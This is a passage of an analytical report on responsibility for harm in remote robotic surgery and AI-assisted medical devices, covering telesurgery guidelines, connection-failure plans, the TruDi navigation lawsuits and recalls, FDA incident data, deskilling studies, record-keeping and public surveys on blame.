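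Rediff (2026) quotes Dasgupta as crediting the success partly to "responsible AI". The clinic's announcement doesn't mention AI, and Dasgupta told Hello Rayo that the robot is "completely controlled from a console", so it is unclear what the AI contributed.

### Thirty-five miles across Florida

On 25 October 2026, Vipul Patel operated from AdventHealth Celebration, near Orlando, to remove the prostate of a 66-year-old man 35 miles away at AdventHealth Minneola. Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin surgeon removes cancer patient's prostate from 56 km away* calls it the first reported robotic telesurgery between two US hospitals. The robot was again a Toumai.

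A second surgeon, Marcio Moschovas, stayed with the patient, along with a medical team ready to intervene. According to NDTV's *Indian-American Doctor Performs Surgery From 56 Km Away In 1st Telerobotic Surgery*, Moschovas was also the study's co-principal investigator, so he presumably knew the protocol as well as anyone. But in an emergency, he might have had to interrupt a colleague who had performed more than 21,000 robotic prostate removals, in a study that both men wanted to succeed. Although there is no sign that he would have hesitated, a hospital could avoid this risk by giving someone outside the study the authority to stop the operation.

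The FDA had authorised the research under an investigational device exemption, which lets researchers study a device but doesn't approve it for ordinary use. The researchers are assessing how reliable and secure the network is and how safe and effective the surgery is. They had already carried out ten operations between Orlando and Luanda, the capital of Angola. For the first, in June 2025, Patel's surgical team was in Angola in case of complications, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth surgeon performs transcontinental robotic telesurgery*.

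Less is public about the Florida operation than about the one in Gibraltar. Hindustan Times, NDTV and Mint's *Cancer surgery from 35 miles away* don't report the signal delay or describe what each surgeon could see. For the fallback plan, they report only that a qualified surgeon and a team were present. Researchers have to give the FDA a written plan for this kind of study, so a fuller protocol probably exists, but outsiders can't compare it with what happened.

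### Which surgeon is responsible

Two professional documents offer a more detailed picture of how such operations should work. Fong, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery*, present 21 recommendations from a conference of the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association. Mori, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition*, set out the rules of the Japan Surgical Society. Both classify operations by who controls the robot, who is responsible for the patient and who responds to an emergency:

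| Arrangement | Controls the robot | Main responsibility | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telementoring without remote control (both documents) | Local surgeon | Local surgeon | Local surgeon |
| Telesurgical support (Mori and colleagues) | Local and remote surgeons, by switching | Local surgeon | Local surgeon |
| Full remote surgery (Fong and colleagues) | Remote surgeon | Remote surgeon | Emergency response practitioner |
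| Full telesurgery (Mori and colleagues) | Remote surgeon | Remote surgeon | Local staff other than surgeons |

Fong and colleagues use "full" to mean that the remote surgeon controls the robot. Mori and colleagues use it only when the patient's hospital also has no surgeon who could do the operation, an arrangement that Japan doesn't currently allow.

The operations in Gibraltar and Florida could therefore fall into different categories depending on the scheme. If Dasgupta controlled the robot throughout, he is responsible for the patient under Fong and colleagues' scheme. Under the Japanese scheme, the presence of Allan and Hughes makes the operation closer to telesurgical support, in which the local surgeon has the main responsibility. The same applies to Patel and Moschovas.

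Neither answer would be adequate after a real injury. If the remote surgeon tore a vein and the local surgeon then took too long to open the abdomen, an investigator would have to examine the two failures separately.

### When the connection fails

Suppose the connection fails while the remote surgeon is freeing the prostate from nearby veins. Neither document contains a timetable, so the minutes here are illustrative.

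In the first seconds after the connection drops, the remote surgeon's picture freezes and her commands stop reaching the robot. Mori and colleagues require robots that can limit the effects of an interruption. They also expect the teams to have confirmed beforehand that losing, switching and restoring the line won't affect the robot. Fong and colleagues call for an automatic switch to a backup network and a warning to both teams. They also want the network to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year, though all of it could fall during one operation.

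If the two operating rooms lose contact, their staff should be talking again within a minute. The Japanese guidelines by Mori and colleagues require a separate line for conversation and video of the room, as well as an emergency method such as mobile phones. The remote surgeon may know best what she was about to do, but she can't see whether the patient is bleeding, so the guidelines let the local surgeon or local staff decide whether to suspend or end the telesurgery.

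Fong and colleagues instead want the teams to agree, at a briefing before the operation, on who decides in each type of emergency. The Japanese rule seems safer when the connection is lost, because it works even if nobody can reach the remote surgeon. Naming a decision-maker in advance may be more useful when the connection is only slow, since the remote surgeon is likely to notice the lag first.

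Over the next few minutes, the local surgeon looks for bleeding and decides whether to wait. Mori and colleagues require an emergency manual with criteria for stopping the telesurgery and for converting to keyhole or open surgery. If there is a second console beside the patient, the local surgeon may be able to take control of the robot and continue the operation. The console has to record each switch of control between the surgeons, which would show who had the controls when an injury occurred. If AI were adjusting the commands, an investigator would also need a record of its adjustments.

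If the patient is bleeding or the connection doesn't return, the team detaches the robot, and the local surgeon continues with keyhole instruments or opens the abdomen. Under the Japanese guidelines, the local team must be able to complete the operation without the remote surgeon. Fong and colleagues ask for a local surgeon who can either perform the procedure or control a haemorrhage. A surgeon who can only control the bleeding could save the patient's life but might have to leave the operation unfinished until the connection returned or the patient reached another hospital. Fong and colleagues require smaller hospitals to have a plan for such transfers.

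Fong and colleagues recommend that the local surgeon be in the operating room for the critical parts of high-risk procedures and on site for the rest. They define high risk as a greater than 1.5% chance of major bleeding that requires a transfusion. Prostate removal falls just below this threshold, judging by the 1.3% transfusion rate in one of their sources. Both hospitals therefore went further than the recommendation by keeping a surgeon with the patient.

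Fong and colleagues describe gallbladder removal as low-risk, yet its transfusion rate in the database they cite is 2.0%, above their own threshold for low risk. Transfusions are only a rough guide to major bleeding, but the classification could determine whether a second surgeon is in the room when the remote surgeon clips the cystic duct.

The connection may also come back while the local surgeon is working. Neither document has a separate rule for who then decides whether the remote surgeon can resume. It would make sense for the local surgeon to decide, since they know what has changed in the meantime.

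### What the teams sign and the patient hears

Under the Japanese guidelines, the local surgeon and the head of the local hospital are responsible in principle for the results of telesurgical support, including complications. Before each operation, they have to discuss with the remote side whether to share that responsibility, and put the terms in writing.

Fong and colleagues recommend that the whole team agree on everyone's responsibilities before the day of surgery. They also recommend that the whole team share medical liability for bad outcomes. Only 76% of the expert panel voted for shared liability, below the conference's 80% threshold, but the recommendation was still adopted because an independent ten-person jury unanimously approved it. Fong and colleagues rate the evidence for it as low quality.

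Their list of team members includes the remote surgeon, the practitioner at the patient's side, nurses and anaesthesia staff, but not the robot's maker or the network provider, although one of them may well be at fault for a lost connection. The recommendation concerns medical liability, so it doesn't rule out separate claims against companies. But a nurse who shares the blame for a network failure would be a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Some of the authors disclose that they work for companies that make surgical robots, including MicroPort's robotics business.

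Fong and colleagues want the consent discussion to cover why the operation is remote, what the alternatives are, who is responsible for what, how the network or equipment could fail, and what the emergency plan is, including conversion.

In Japan, a local doctor must tell the patient that the remote surgeon will perform part of the operation and receive the patient's personal information, and that the local team can continue safely if the equipment fails. This last assurance depends on the local surgeon's ability. Under the general rule, that surgeon needs either previous experience of the procedure or direct instruction in it at least once, though specialist societies may set their own requirements. A single session of instruction seems insufficient to support the assurance.

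### A distant expert without the controls

In telementoring, a remote expert watches the operation and advises the local surgeon, who makes every movement. The expert can speak or draw lines and arrows on the local surgeon's monitor, and these drawings are the closest human equivalent of an AI overlay.

Both documents leave responsibility for the patient with the local surgeon. Mori and colleagues require mentors to be skilled and to hold specialist qualifications for keyhole or robotic surgery, but they set no specific requirements for the surgeon being advised. The less experienced person may therefore have to recognise and reject an expert's bad advice. The trainees in the AI navigation study were in a similar position.

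A mentor may still bear some responsibility. Fong and colleagues say that a remote surgeon's liability may depend on her role in directing the procedure, whether or not she controls the instruments. A mentor who tells a hesitant surgeon to clip a particular tube immediately is directing that step. National law may not settle when a mentor is responsible. *Telecirugía*, an opinion column in El Mostrador, argues that in Chile it isn't clear where a mentor's advice ends and medical responsibility begins.

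This comparison supports letting the surgeon overrule an AI adviser. But it doesn't justify blaming only her when the advice is wrong, because a human adviser in the same position could share the blame.

A surgeon can ask a human mentor why he drew a line where he did. The mentor may notice that she has misunderstood an arrow, admit that he isn't sure, or suggest that she stop. He can also sign an agreement before the operation and explain himself afterwards. An overlay can't do any of this, so its maker or the hospital would have to sign instead. An agreement like those Mori and colleagues require could state who is responsible if the overlay marks the wrong duct, and what error rate the maker has measured.

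The AI adviser is easier to judge than a human mentor in one respect, because its maker can measure its errors on recorded operations, whereas a hospital has to judge a mentor by his qualifications and past cases.

Some mentors can also take over the instruments. Fong and colleagues think mentoring without this ability could become standard practice, but they want more studies and a clearer division of responsibilities before mentors routinely take control. The same caution would be reasonable for software that moves from marking the duct to steering toward it.

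### Robots on the ward and in the home

When a doctor uses a telepresence robot to talk to a patient or advise a nurse, the possible harms also include a missed symptom or a misunderstanding.

In 2019, a doctor at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California used a robot's video screen to tell a patient that he was dying. The patient's family complained publicly about the decision to deliver the news by video. The robot had worked as intended, and a faster connection or a better log of commands wouldn't have addressed their complaint.

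In Gibraltar, people beside the robot were ready to help if the remote surgeon lost control. Home robots can reverse this arrangement, with a remote person helping when the AI can't do the job. When 1X opened orders for its home humanoid, NEO, in October 2025, it offered to have its staff guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. If the connection fails during such a session, the only people present are members of the household, who lack a surgical team's training and may be in the robot's way.

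It isn't clear who would be responsible for an accident that happens as control passes from the software to the employee. Suppose the software gives the robot a poor grip on a pan of hot water, and the employee takes over just as the pan slips. She was in control when it fell, but like the surgeon in the fast clip case, she had no time to prevent the accident. A record that showed only who was in control would still make her seem responsible.

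The surgical guidelines are of limited use here because they assume a trained team beside the robot and an agreement between two hospitals. A company could still adopt some of their precautions by telling the household when an employee is in control, what that person can see, how to stop the robot and what will happen if the connection drops.

### Successes in print

Hospitals have good reasons to publicise a successful operation. The Government of Gibraltar's *Historic live Gibraltar telesurgery showcased at Europe’s leading urology congress* (2026) estimates that media coverage reached more than 100 million people. Near misses rarely get that kind of attention. The London Clinic's announcement gives the delay but not the length of the operation, the blood loss or the number of interruptions to the connection, so the public might never have known if the picture had frozen for 20 seconds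 and then recovered.

News reports can also confuse separate operations. According to Rediff, the patient on 4 March was an unnamed 52-year-old. Paul Buxton, who is 62, had his operation on 11 February as part of a trial between the same hospitals. Fox News treats the two operations as one, so anyone relying on its report would link Buxton's recovery to the wrong operation.

The medical literature is more careful but incomplete. Fong and colleagues report that surgeons have performed more than 500 remote robotic operations on people, yet their table of published studies covers at most 216 patients. Eight of the 21 studies describe a single patient. The largest is a randomised trial with 72 patients, which found that remote surgery on the prostate and kidney was not inferior to local surgery. As evidence that remote surgery can work when experts perform it, this trial is much better than a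 case report.

The table lists only two conversions, both in an early series between Baltimore and Rome. One patient had a severe heart rhythm disturbance, and the other had adhesions that kept the surgeons from isolating the kidney. Neither case tested what a team does after losing the connection. In a later series of five operations between Hangzhou and Alaer, the table records one "instrument adverse event", but not what went wrong or who noticed it.

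A serious problem can easily go undetected in a short series of operations. If the connection failed in one operation out of 20, there would be a 57% chance of seeing no failures in the ten operations between Orlando and Luanda and the one within Florida. If it failed in one out of 100, the chance would be about 90%.

These operations provide even less evidence about AI advice. Fong and colleagues describe AI, automation and remote surgery as advancing "along largely independent paths". If these technologies are combined, a remote surgeon would have to catch an incorrect AI overlay through a video link, and her colleagues beside the patient might be looking at the same overlay. Those colleagues would be a better safeguard if they watched the video without the overlay, but the published accounts from Gibraltar and Florida don't describe this arrangement.

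## Incident reports, lawsuits and hospital records

When software misleads a surgeon during an operation, the public usually learns of it through a report to a regulator, a recall or a lawsuit. Unlike the experiments, these records concern patients who came to harm. They leave out operations in which the surgeon noticed the error and continued safely, so they can't show how often surgeons catch the software's mistakes.

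### TruDi and two strokes

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its US clearance record, *K231862* (2023), describes an aid for locating a surgical instrument, which the surgeon moves by hand. TruDi is not a robot, and its AI only gives advice. The sinuses lie close to the brain, the optic nerves and the carotid arteries, so an error of a few millimetres can be serious.

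Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi, which had been on sale for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before then, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. These reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one, fluid from around the brain leaked from a patient's nose. In another, the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas.

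Erin Ralph had her operation in Fort Worth on 23 June 2022, according to a court filing cited in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). The surgeon, Marc Dean, inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Ralph's suit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, that he injured a carotid artery and that a clot formed. She had a stroke and spent five days in intensive care. Surgeons removed a section of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later, she still found it hard to walk without a brace.

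Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation, with the same surgeon and navigation system, on 19 May 2023. Her suit alleges that her carotid artery "blew" and that blood sprayed onto an Acclarent representative who was watching. She had a stroke that day. The suit also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool" and that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

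The meaning of the 80% figure depends on what Acclarent was measuring. The company says that the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points chosen by the surgeon. An 80% score for labelling small bony compartments would not mean an 80% chance of showing an instrument in the right place. Reuters couldn't review the supporting documents, which are under a protective order.

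Most of the injury reports concern the position of the instrument, while the machine-learning function the company advertised concerns anatomy and routes. A navigation system without AI can also display the wrong position. The machine learning may have contributed to the errors, but the company's description doesn't show how.

Fernihough's suit also claims that Dean warned Acclarent about unresolved problems before the company added AI. Reuters couldn't establish whether he did. A warning would strengthen the case against the company, but it would also mean that Dean had a particular reason to check the display against other evidence. He had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. The payments don't show that he trusted the device too much, and he probably knew it better than most surgeons. His lawyer said he couldn't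 comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. Integra says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries.

Acclarent also says in court filings that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. But it submitted version 3 to the FDA for clearance, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists it under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer". Neither the clearance record nor the recall record shows who wrote the software, so a patient who wants to hold the maker responsible may first have to find out which company that is.

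Both suits were ongoing in February 2026. An AI Incident Database entry created that June, *Incident 1528* (2026), covers Fernihough's operation. It includes the allegations and the companies' denials but no judgment or settlement.

### Three suspects and one deposition

Before suing, Ralph tried to find out what had gone wrong and saw three possible explanations. The surgeon might have been negligent, including in how he used the device. The neuromonitoring doctor, who tracked signals from her nervous system during the operation, might have misread them or failed to pass on a warning. Or the device might have been defective, particularly in how it used AI to show the surgeon where he was operating.

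She already had an affidavit from Dean and a deposition from the neuromonitoring company's representative. Her lawyer told the court both were inconclusive. The monitoring had apparently worked properly, and Dean's records showed that he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". She therefore asked to question Acclarent under oath and to see its documents before deciding whether to sue. Among other things, her lawyer wanted to know who had redesigned the software, and who had checked that it wasn't making "predictive guesses" about the anatomy.

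A trial court agreed, but an appeals court reversed on 7 June 2024, two weeks before what her lawyer said was the deadline for suing Acclarent. In *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), the appeals court explained that she hadn't shown why the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden on it. The court also noted that Acclarent had offered an affidavit naming the AI supplier and stating whether the FDA had approved the addition of AI. It ruled only on procedure, so its decision isn't evidence for or against the device.

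Dean's statement that he didn't know he was near the artery is compatible with three explanations. He may have relied on a display that showed the instrument somewhere safer. He may have lost his bearings while the display was correct. Or the display may have been slightly wrong, and he missed signs in the endoscope picture that should have made him doubt it. In the last case, the surgeon would have made an error of commission by following the software's error.

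The blame in these suits doesn't follow the pattern that Elish describes, because the two patients pursued the companies even though a surgeon guided the instrument by hand. Ralph's lawyers filed a motion in January 2025 to obtain evidence from Dean as a "nonparty", so he was not a defendant in her suit at that point. Reuters describes Fernihough's suit as one against Acclarent and several manufacturers. The operator can still become a moral crumple zone in such a case, because a company may defend itself by arguing that he misused a sound device.

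### A twelvefold rise in reports

The number of TruDi reports rose from 8 in about three years to at least 100 in about four, so the yearly number rose roughly ninefold. Chance alone can't plausibly explain such a large increase, but TruDi's error rate per operation could have stayed the same.

The public reports don't include the number of operations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that surgeons used TruDi 8,000 times before 2021 and 40,000 times afterwards, and that something went wrong in 1% of operations throughout. If hospitals and the company reported a tenth of the problems in the first period and a quarter in the second, the FDA would receive exactly 8 reports and then 100. The table compares this with a case in which the device became much worse:

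| | Before AI | After AI, same error rate | After AI, higher error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 8,000 | 40,000 | 16,000 |
| Problems per 100 operations | 1 | 1 | 6.25 |
| Actual problems | 80 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Share that someone reports | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |

The bottom row alone doesn't distinguish the last two columns. Sales figures would help, but even a reliable count of operations would leave the reporting rate unknown.

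Reporting habits change. A company's announcement of new technology may lead surgeons to suspect the software where they would once have blamed themselves, and news of a lawsuit can prompt others to report old incidents. The notice for TruDi's 2023 recall asked customers to report any problems to the company, and US rules require manufacturers to pass certain reports on to the FDA. The agency warns that reports often lack detail, that it sometimes receives several about the same incident, and that reports alone can't establish blame.

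Integra's reply is therefore fair about any single report but less convincing about the whole series. Many of the injury reports describe the same kind of fault, an instrument that wasn't where the screen showed it, which is a good reason to test the device for it. The company is probably best placed to count the operations, and publishing a rate for each software version would support its case more than pointing out the limits of the reports.

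A count of injuries also reveals almost nothing about how often surgeons catch errors. Suppose ten patients were hurt because a surgeon followed a wrong position on the display. The display might have been wrong in 1,000 operations, with surgeons catching 99% of the errors, or in 20, with surgeons catching half. The injury reports would look the same in both cases. Experiments in which researchers plant the errors, like the one where surgeons accepted most of the wrong overlays, are still the only way to measure that rate directly.

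### Two recalls for wrong positions

Recalls are better evidence than individual reports because the company acknowledges a fault. Acclarent has recalled TruDi products at least twice for showing instruments in the wrong place.

The first recall began on 12 November 2021, within weeks of the AI announcement. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), a copy of the FDA record, lists 1,543 incorrectly calibrated suction instruments. The stated risks include damage to the carotid artery or the optic nerve "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error", which makes the surgeon the last safeguard against a false position. Bad calibration alone could have produced reports just like those that followed the introduction of AI.

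The second recall, in September 2023, involved software. After an update to version 2.3.1, the screen could show the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong position. FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists 141 units. Hospitals had to stop using the curette with the system until they installed version 2.3.2. FDA doesn't mention AI in the record, and a design change could include retraining a model or correcting a mistyped measurement, among other things.

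Neither recall explains the two strokes. The 2023 recall concerned curettes, while the suits describe operations with balloons, and the public accounts don't give the software version in use or link the suction instruments to either operation. But the recalls show that TruDi could display a wrong position for at least two reasons, one of which was clearly unrelated to AI. Comparing reports from before and after 2021 would therefore measure the combined effect of the AI and 1,543 faulty instruments.

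Whether the surgeon noticed would also depend on the kind of error. Most surgeons would realise something was wrong if the display showed the tip of an instrument inside solid bone, but if the tip was off by 3 mm in open space, the picture would look normal until the instrument touched something.

### Other devices that use AI

Reuters also searched the FDA's reports for the 1,357 products on the agency's list of AI devices. It found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

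The true share of reports that involve software could be higher or lower. A surgeon who finds that an instrument was in the wrong place may write "inaccurate navigation" without mentioning software, because she can't tell what caused the error. A report that does mention software may concern a frozen screen rather than a wrong prediction. The FDA compiled its list by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms and says the list isn't comprehensive.

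At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implantable heart monitors, which use AI to reduce false alerts, had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. A doctor who relied on the alerts and so missed an event would be making an error of omission. Medtronic reviewed all 16 reports and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or to the way the data were displayed. Medtronic said that no patients were harmed, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

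If Medtronic is right, 15 of the 16 reports are misleading as evidence about the algorithm. They are still evidence about the product, because a doctor who can't find an alert on a confusing display is no better off than one whose device never raised it. Calling this "user confusion" blames the user, although a clearer display might have prevented it.

Recalls of AI devices are also fairly common. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls, in a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025. Reuters reports that 43% of the recalls, or about 78, came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The 60 devices averaged three recalls each, so a few products may account for much of the total. A recall of an AI device can be for a fault outside the AI, as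 with TruDi's curettes, and hospitals may only have to install an update.

Early recalls are consistent with much of the testing taking place after sale. Makers of most AI devices don't have to test them on patients before selling them in the US, because they can cite an earlier device as a precedent, even one without AI. The FDA cleared TruDi version 3 in 28 days. Current and former employees told Reuters that the agency also lost about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one important unit in early 2025. These scientists had tried to "break" devices' algorithms under varied clinical conditions and checked whether performance deteriorated over time. With less of this work before sale, regulators have to rely more on incident reports to find problems, and the reports are poorly suited to that task.

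### Surgical robots before AI advice

The history of surgical robots shows why incident reports should be compared with the number of operations. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA had received between 2000 and 2013, mostly about da Vinci robots. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The number of reports grew sharply over the period, but so did the number of robotic operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated that the rate of deaths and injuries had stayed fairly constant since 2007, at about 83 per 100,000 procedures. This is a real counterpart to the middle column of the TruDi table.

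The rate underestimates total harm because hospitals don't report everything. It is more useful for comparisons. In heart, chest, head and neck surgery, reported deaths, injuries and conversions to another technique were about twice as frequent per procedure as in gynaecology and urology, where surgeons used robots most. The first group of operations is inherently riskier, so the robots may not explain the difference.

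Many of the malfunctions were obvious. Burnt or broken pieces fell into patients, instruments gave off electrical sparks, and video feeds failed. The team switched to surgery without the robot in about 7% of the reported events and restarted the system in about 3%. An operator can respond like this when a machine visibly breaks, but nothing alerts her when a navigation display is a few millimetres off. Even if the da Vinci record shows that surgical teams cope well with faults they can see, it offers little reassurance about faults in AI advice.

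In gallbladder surgery, the choice between robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery may affect the risk even without AI advice. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata and colleagues, 2023) compared more than a million patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Between 2010 and 2019, about 0.7% of patients who had robotic surgery suffered a bile duct injury that needed surgical repair, compared with 0.2% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery.

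The robots in use then copied the surgeon's movements and did not tell her which tube to clip. Kalata and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but insurance claims contain little about how inflamed the gallbladder was or how many robotic operations the surgeon had done. Robotic gallbladder removal was still unusual during most of the period, so the difference may partly reflect inexperience and may have shrunk since.

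The difference could mislead a hospital that introduces AI. Suppose an overlay reduces bile duct injuries in robotic operations from 7 to 5 per 1,000. If the hospital compared its AI-assisted robotic operations with its ordinary keyhole operations, it would find 5 injuries per 1,000 against 2, and might conclude that the overlay was dangerous even though it had prevented more than a quarter of the injuries. The fair comparison is between robotic operations with and without the overlay, preferably by the same surgeons on similar patients.

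### Doctors who work without the AI again

Hospital records can also suggest whether doctors get worse at their work after using AI. The best-known example is a Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). It compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before four centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, detected adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

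The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

The doctors had not necessarily lost skill. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the patients or staff may have changed, and busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations.

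A change of habit seems at least as plausible as a loss of skill. A doctor used to seeing a coloured box around each suspicious growth may search less actively when no boxes appear, even if she could still recognise an adenoma when someone pointed to it. She could correct a habit quickly, perhaps after a reminder at the start of the session, but a lost skill would require retraining. To tell the two apart, researchers could show the same doctors still images with the growth in the centre. If the doctors recognised the growths as well as before, they had probably been searching less actively rather than forgetting what to look for.

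The 6-point figure from the colonoscopy study may not apply to surgery. Surgeons have to find the cystic duct in every gallbladder operation, whereas most colonoscopies in the study turned up no adenoma, so it is harder for surgeons to stop looking altogether. But they might still do less dissection to confirm what the overlay has already coloured in, leaving them with less to go on when the overlay is wrong or absent.

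A hospital could check whether surgeons who use AI overlays are getting worse at finding the ducts themselves, without withholding a useful tool from patients. Once or twice a year, it could ask them to mark the ducts on recordings of operations shown without overlays, and compare the scores with those from before it introduced the tool. If the scores fell, the hospital would know that its surgeons had become less able to catch the tool's errors. The decline would also matter in deciding who was responsible for an injury, because the hospital chose the tool and could have noticed its effect.

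### What a device would have to record

In the TruDi cases, nobody outside the litigation can say what the screen showed when the arteries tore. A recording of the screen would help, but it wouldn't show whether the displayed instrument position was correct.

Imagine that TruDi shows an instrument 5 mm from the carotid artery, and the surgeon advances it and tears the artery. Several faults could lead to this, and each would leave a different trace in a good record:

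| Possible fault | What the record would reveal |
|---|---|
| The instrument was badly calibrated | Its stored calibration doesn't match a measurement of the same instrument after the operation |
| The scan no longer lined up with the patient's head | Fixed landmarks appear in the wrong place on the display |
| The software miscalculated the position | Sound tracking data produce a wrong position when engineers rerun the same version |
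| The AI mislabelled the anatomy or drew an unsafe path | The position was right, but the label or path conflicts with the scan |
| The surgeon misread or ignored the display | The position, labels and path were all right, and the instrument still went too far |

To make these checks, an investigator would need the patient's scan, the raw tracking signals, the identity and calibration of each instrument, the software version, a record of everything shown on the screen and the video from the endoscope. The hospital would also have to keep the instrument instead of throwing it away or sending it back to the company.

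Rerunning the data from an operation helps only if the company can restore the software exactly as it was at the time, including the trained model. This is fairly simple for a locked algorithm, but if the software learned from use, the company would have to save a copy before each operation, or nobody could later reproduce its mistake.

All the recordings need a common clock. If the video and the tracking data were out of sync by half a second, an instrument moving at 20 mm/s would appear up to 10 mm from its true position. This recording error could be larger than the navigation error under investigation.

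For a robot with shared control, the record must also contain the surgeon's command, the machine's command and the weight the arbitration rule gave to each. For a telepresence robot, it should show when control passed between the software and the remote operator, and what the operator could see in the seconds before each handover. Otherwise the operator may be blamed for dropping a pan that was already slipping when she took over.

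Storage is hardly an obstacle. Twenty measurements taken 50 times a second for three hours would fill less than 100 megabytes, and three hours of good-quality video about 14 gigabytes. Privacy is a bigger problem, since the video shows a patient's body and staff may speak less freely if they expect a lawyer to listen to the audio. A hospital could allow access only after serious incidents and store the audio separately.

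Even a complete record could show that the correct warning was on the screen but not that the surgeon saw it. Eye tracking would help a little, although people can look at a warning without taking it in. If the surgeon had marked the artery before the AI drew anything, an investigator could at least compare her judgment with the AI's output. Her recollection afterwards is weaker evidence, because by then she knows whether she or the AI was wrong.

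The record also has to be available to someone other than the company whose product is under suspicion. Ralph had to argue in court for documents that Acclarent held, and she lost. A hospital that stored its own copy of the data from every operation could give it to investigators before anyone filed a lawsuit. The hospital would also have an interest in the outcome, so a copy held by an independent body would be better.

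The easiest improvement would be for every device to report how many operations it had assisted with each software version. The FDA could then replace the invented numbers in the first row of the TruDi table with real ones. Devices could also have a button for surgeons to press whenever they saw that the display was wrong, which would record the errors they caught. Busy surgeons would forget to press it, so the count would be too low, but at present the public record doesn't include any count of the errors that surgeons catch.

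## Surveys and mock trials on whom people blame

Even with a complete record of an operation, people still have to decide who should answer for an injury. Researchers study how people decide by presenting invented cases to the public, patients and doctors. The answers can show whom people tend to blame and what changes their minds, but not who is at fault. Some cases involve surgical robots, but the mock-jury experiments, which give the clearest evidence on blame for overruling AI, concern drug doses and scans.

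### Five operations that went wrong

Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, collected 2,191 survey responses from 78 countries in 2020. Volunteers recruited some respondents through their social networks, and others received a dollar each through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Respondents read five short cases in which a patient was harmed and chose whether the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or another party was most responsible.

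The cases covered three levels of autonomy, which three of the researchers had described in an earlier paper, *Exploring public opinion about liability and responsibility in surgical robotics* (2020). At level 1, the surgeon controls the robot or only receives information from it. At level 2, the robot carries out a task under the surgeon's supervision. At level 3, the robot performs the whole operation.

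| Case | Level | Surgeon | Maker | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon in another country cuts a major vessel and a local colleague has to stop the bleeding | 1 | 67.6% (remote surgeon) | 7.7% | 24.6% |
| A robotic telescope malfunctions and misinforms the surgeon, and a blood vessel is cut | 1 | Not given separately | 69.6% | 30.4%, including the surgeon |
| A robot misplaces a spinal screw that the surgeon had programmed correctly | 2 | 24.2% | 63.4% | 12.4% |
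| A robot replaces a hip as planned, but the patient is left in worse pain | 3 | 45.6% | 13.7% | 40.8% |
| A robot using its own new technique for pancreatic cancer can't manage a complication | 3 | 33.4% | 36.7% | 30.0% |

(Some of these percentages come from subtracting the published figures from the totals.)

Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots make more of the decisions, and that people disagree about whom to blame when the robot is fully autonomous. But respondents blamed the maker most often in the telescope case, where the robot only gave advice. In the two cases where most respondents blamed the maker, they had read that the robot malfunctioned or that the surgeon had programmed it correctly. In the hip case, the operation went exactly as planned. A known fault in the machine may therefore explain the answers better than its level of autonomy.

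The telescope case is the closest to a wrong overlay, and the answers suggest that the public would readily blame the maker for bad advice. However, respondents knew that the robot had malfunctioned, whereas the companies in the TruDi lawsuits deny that there was a malfunction. Respondents also didn't learn whether the surgeon had any reason to doubt the telescope.

Jamjoom and colleagues also see support for Elish's moral crumple zone, because many people blamed the surgeon even when she had "no role in decision-making". This is less convincing, because the surgeon refers the patient for the robot's procedure in the cancer case, and recommends and supervises the operation in the hip case. People who blamed her may have been thinking of those choices. A better test would have a different doctor make the referral and have the surgeon only stand by.

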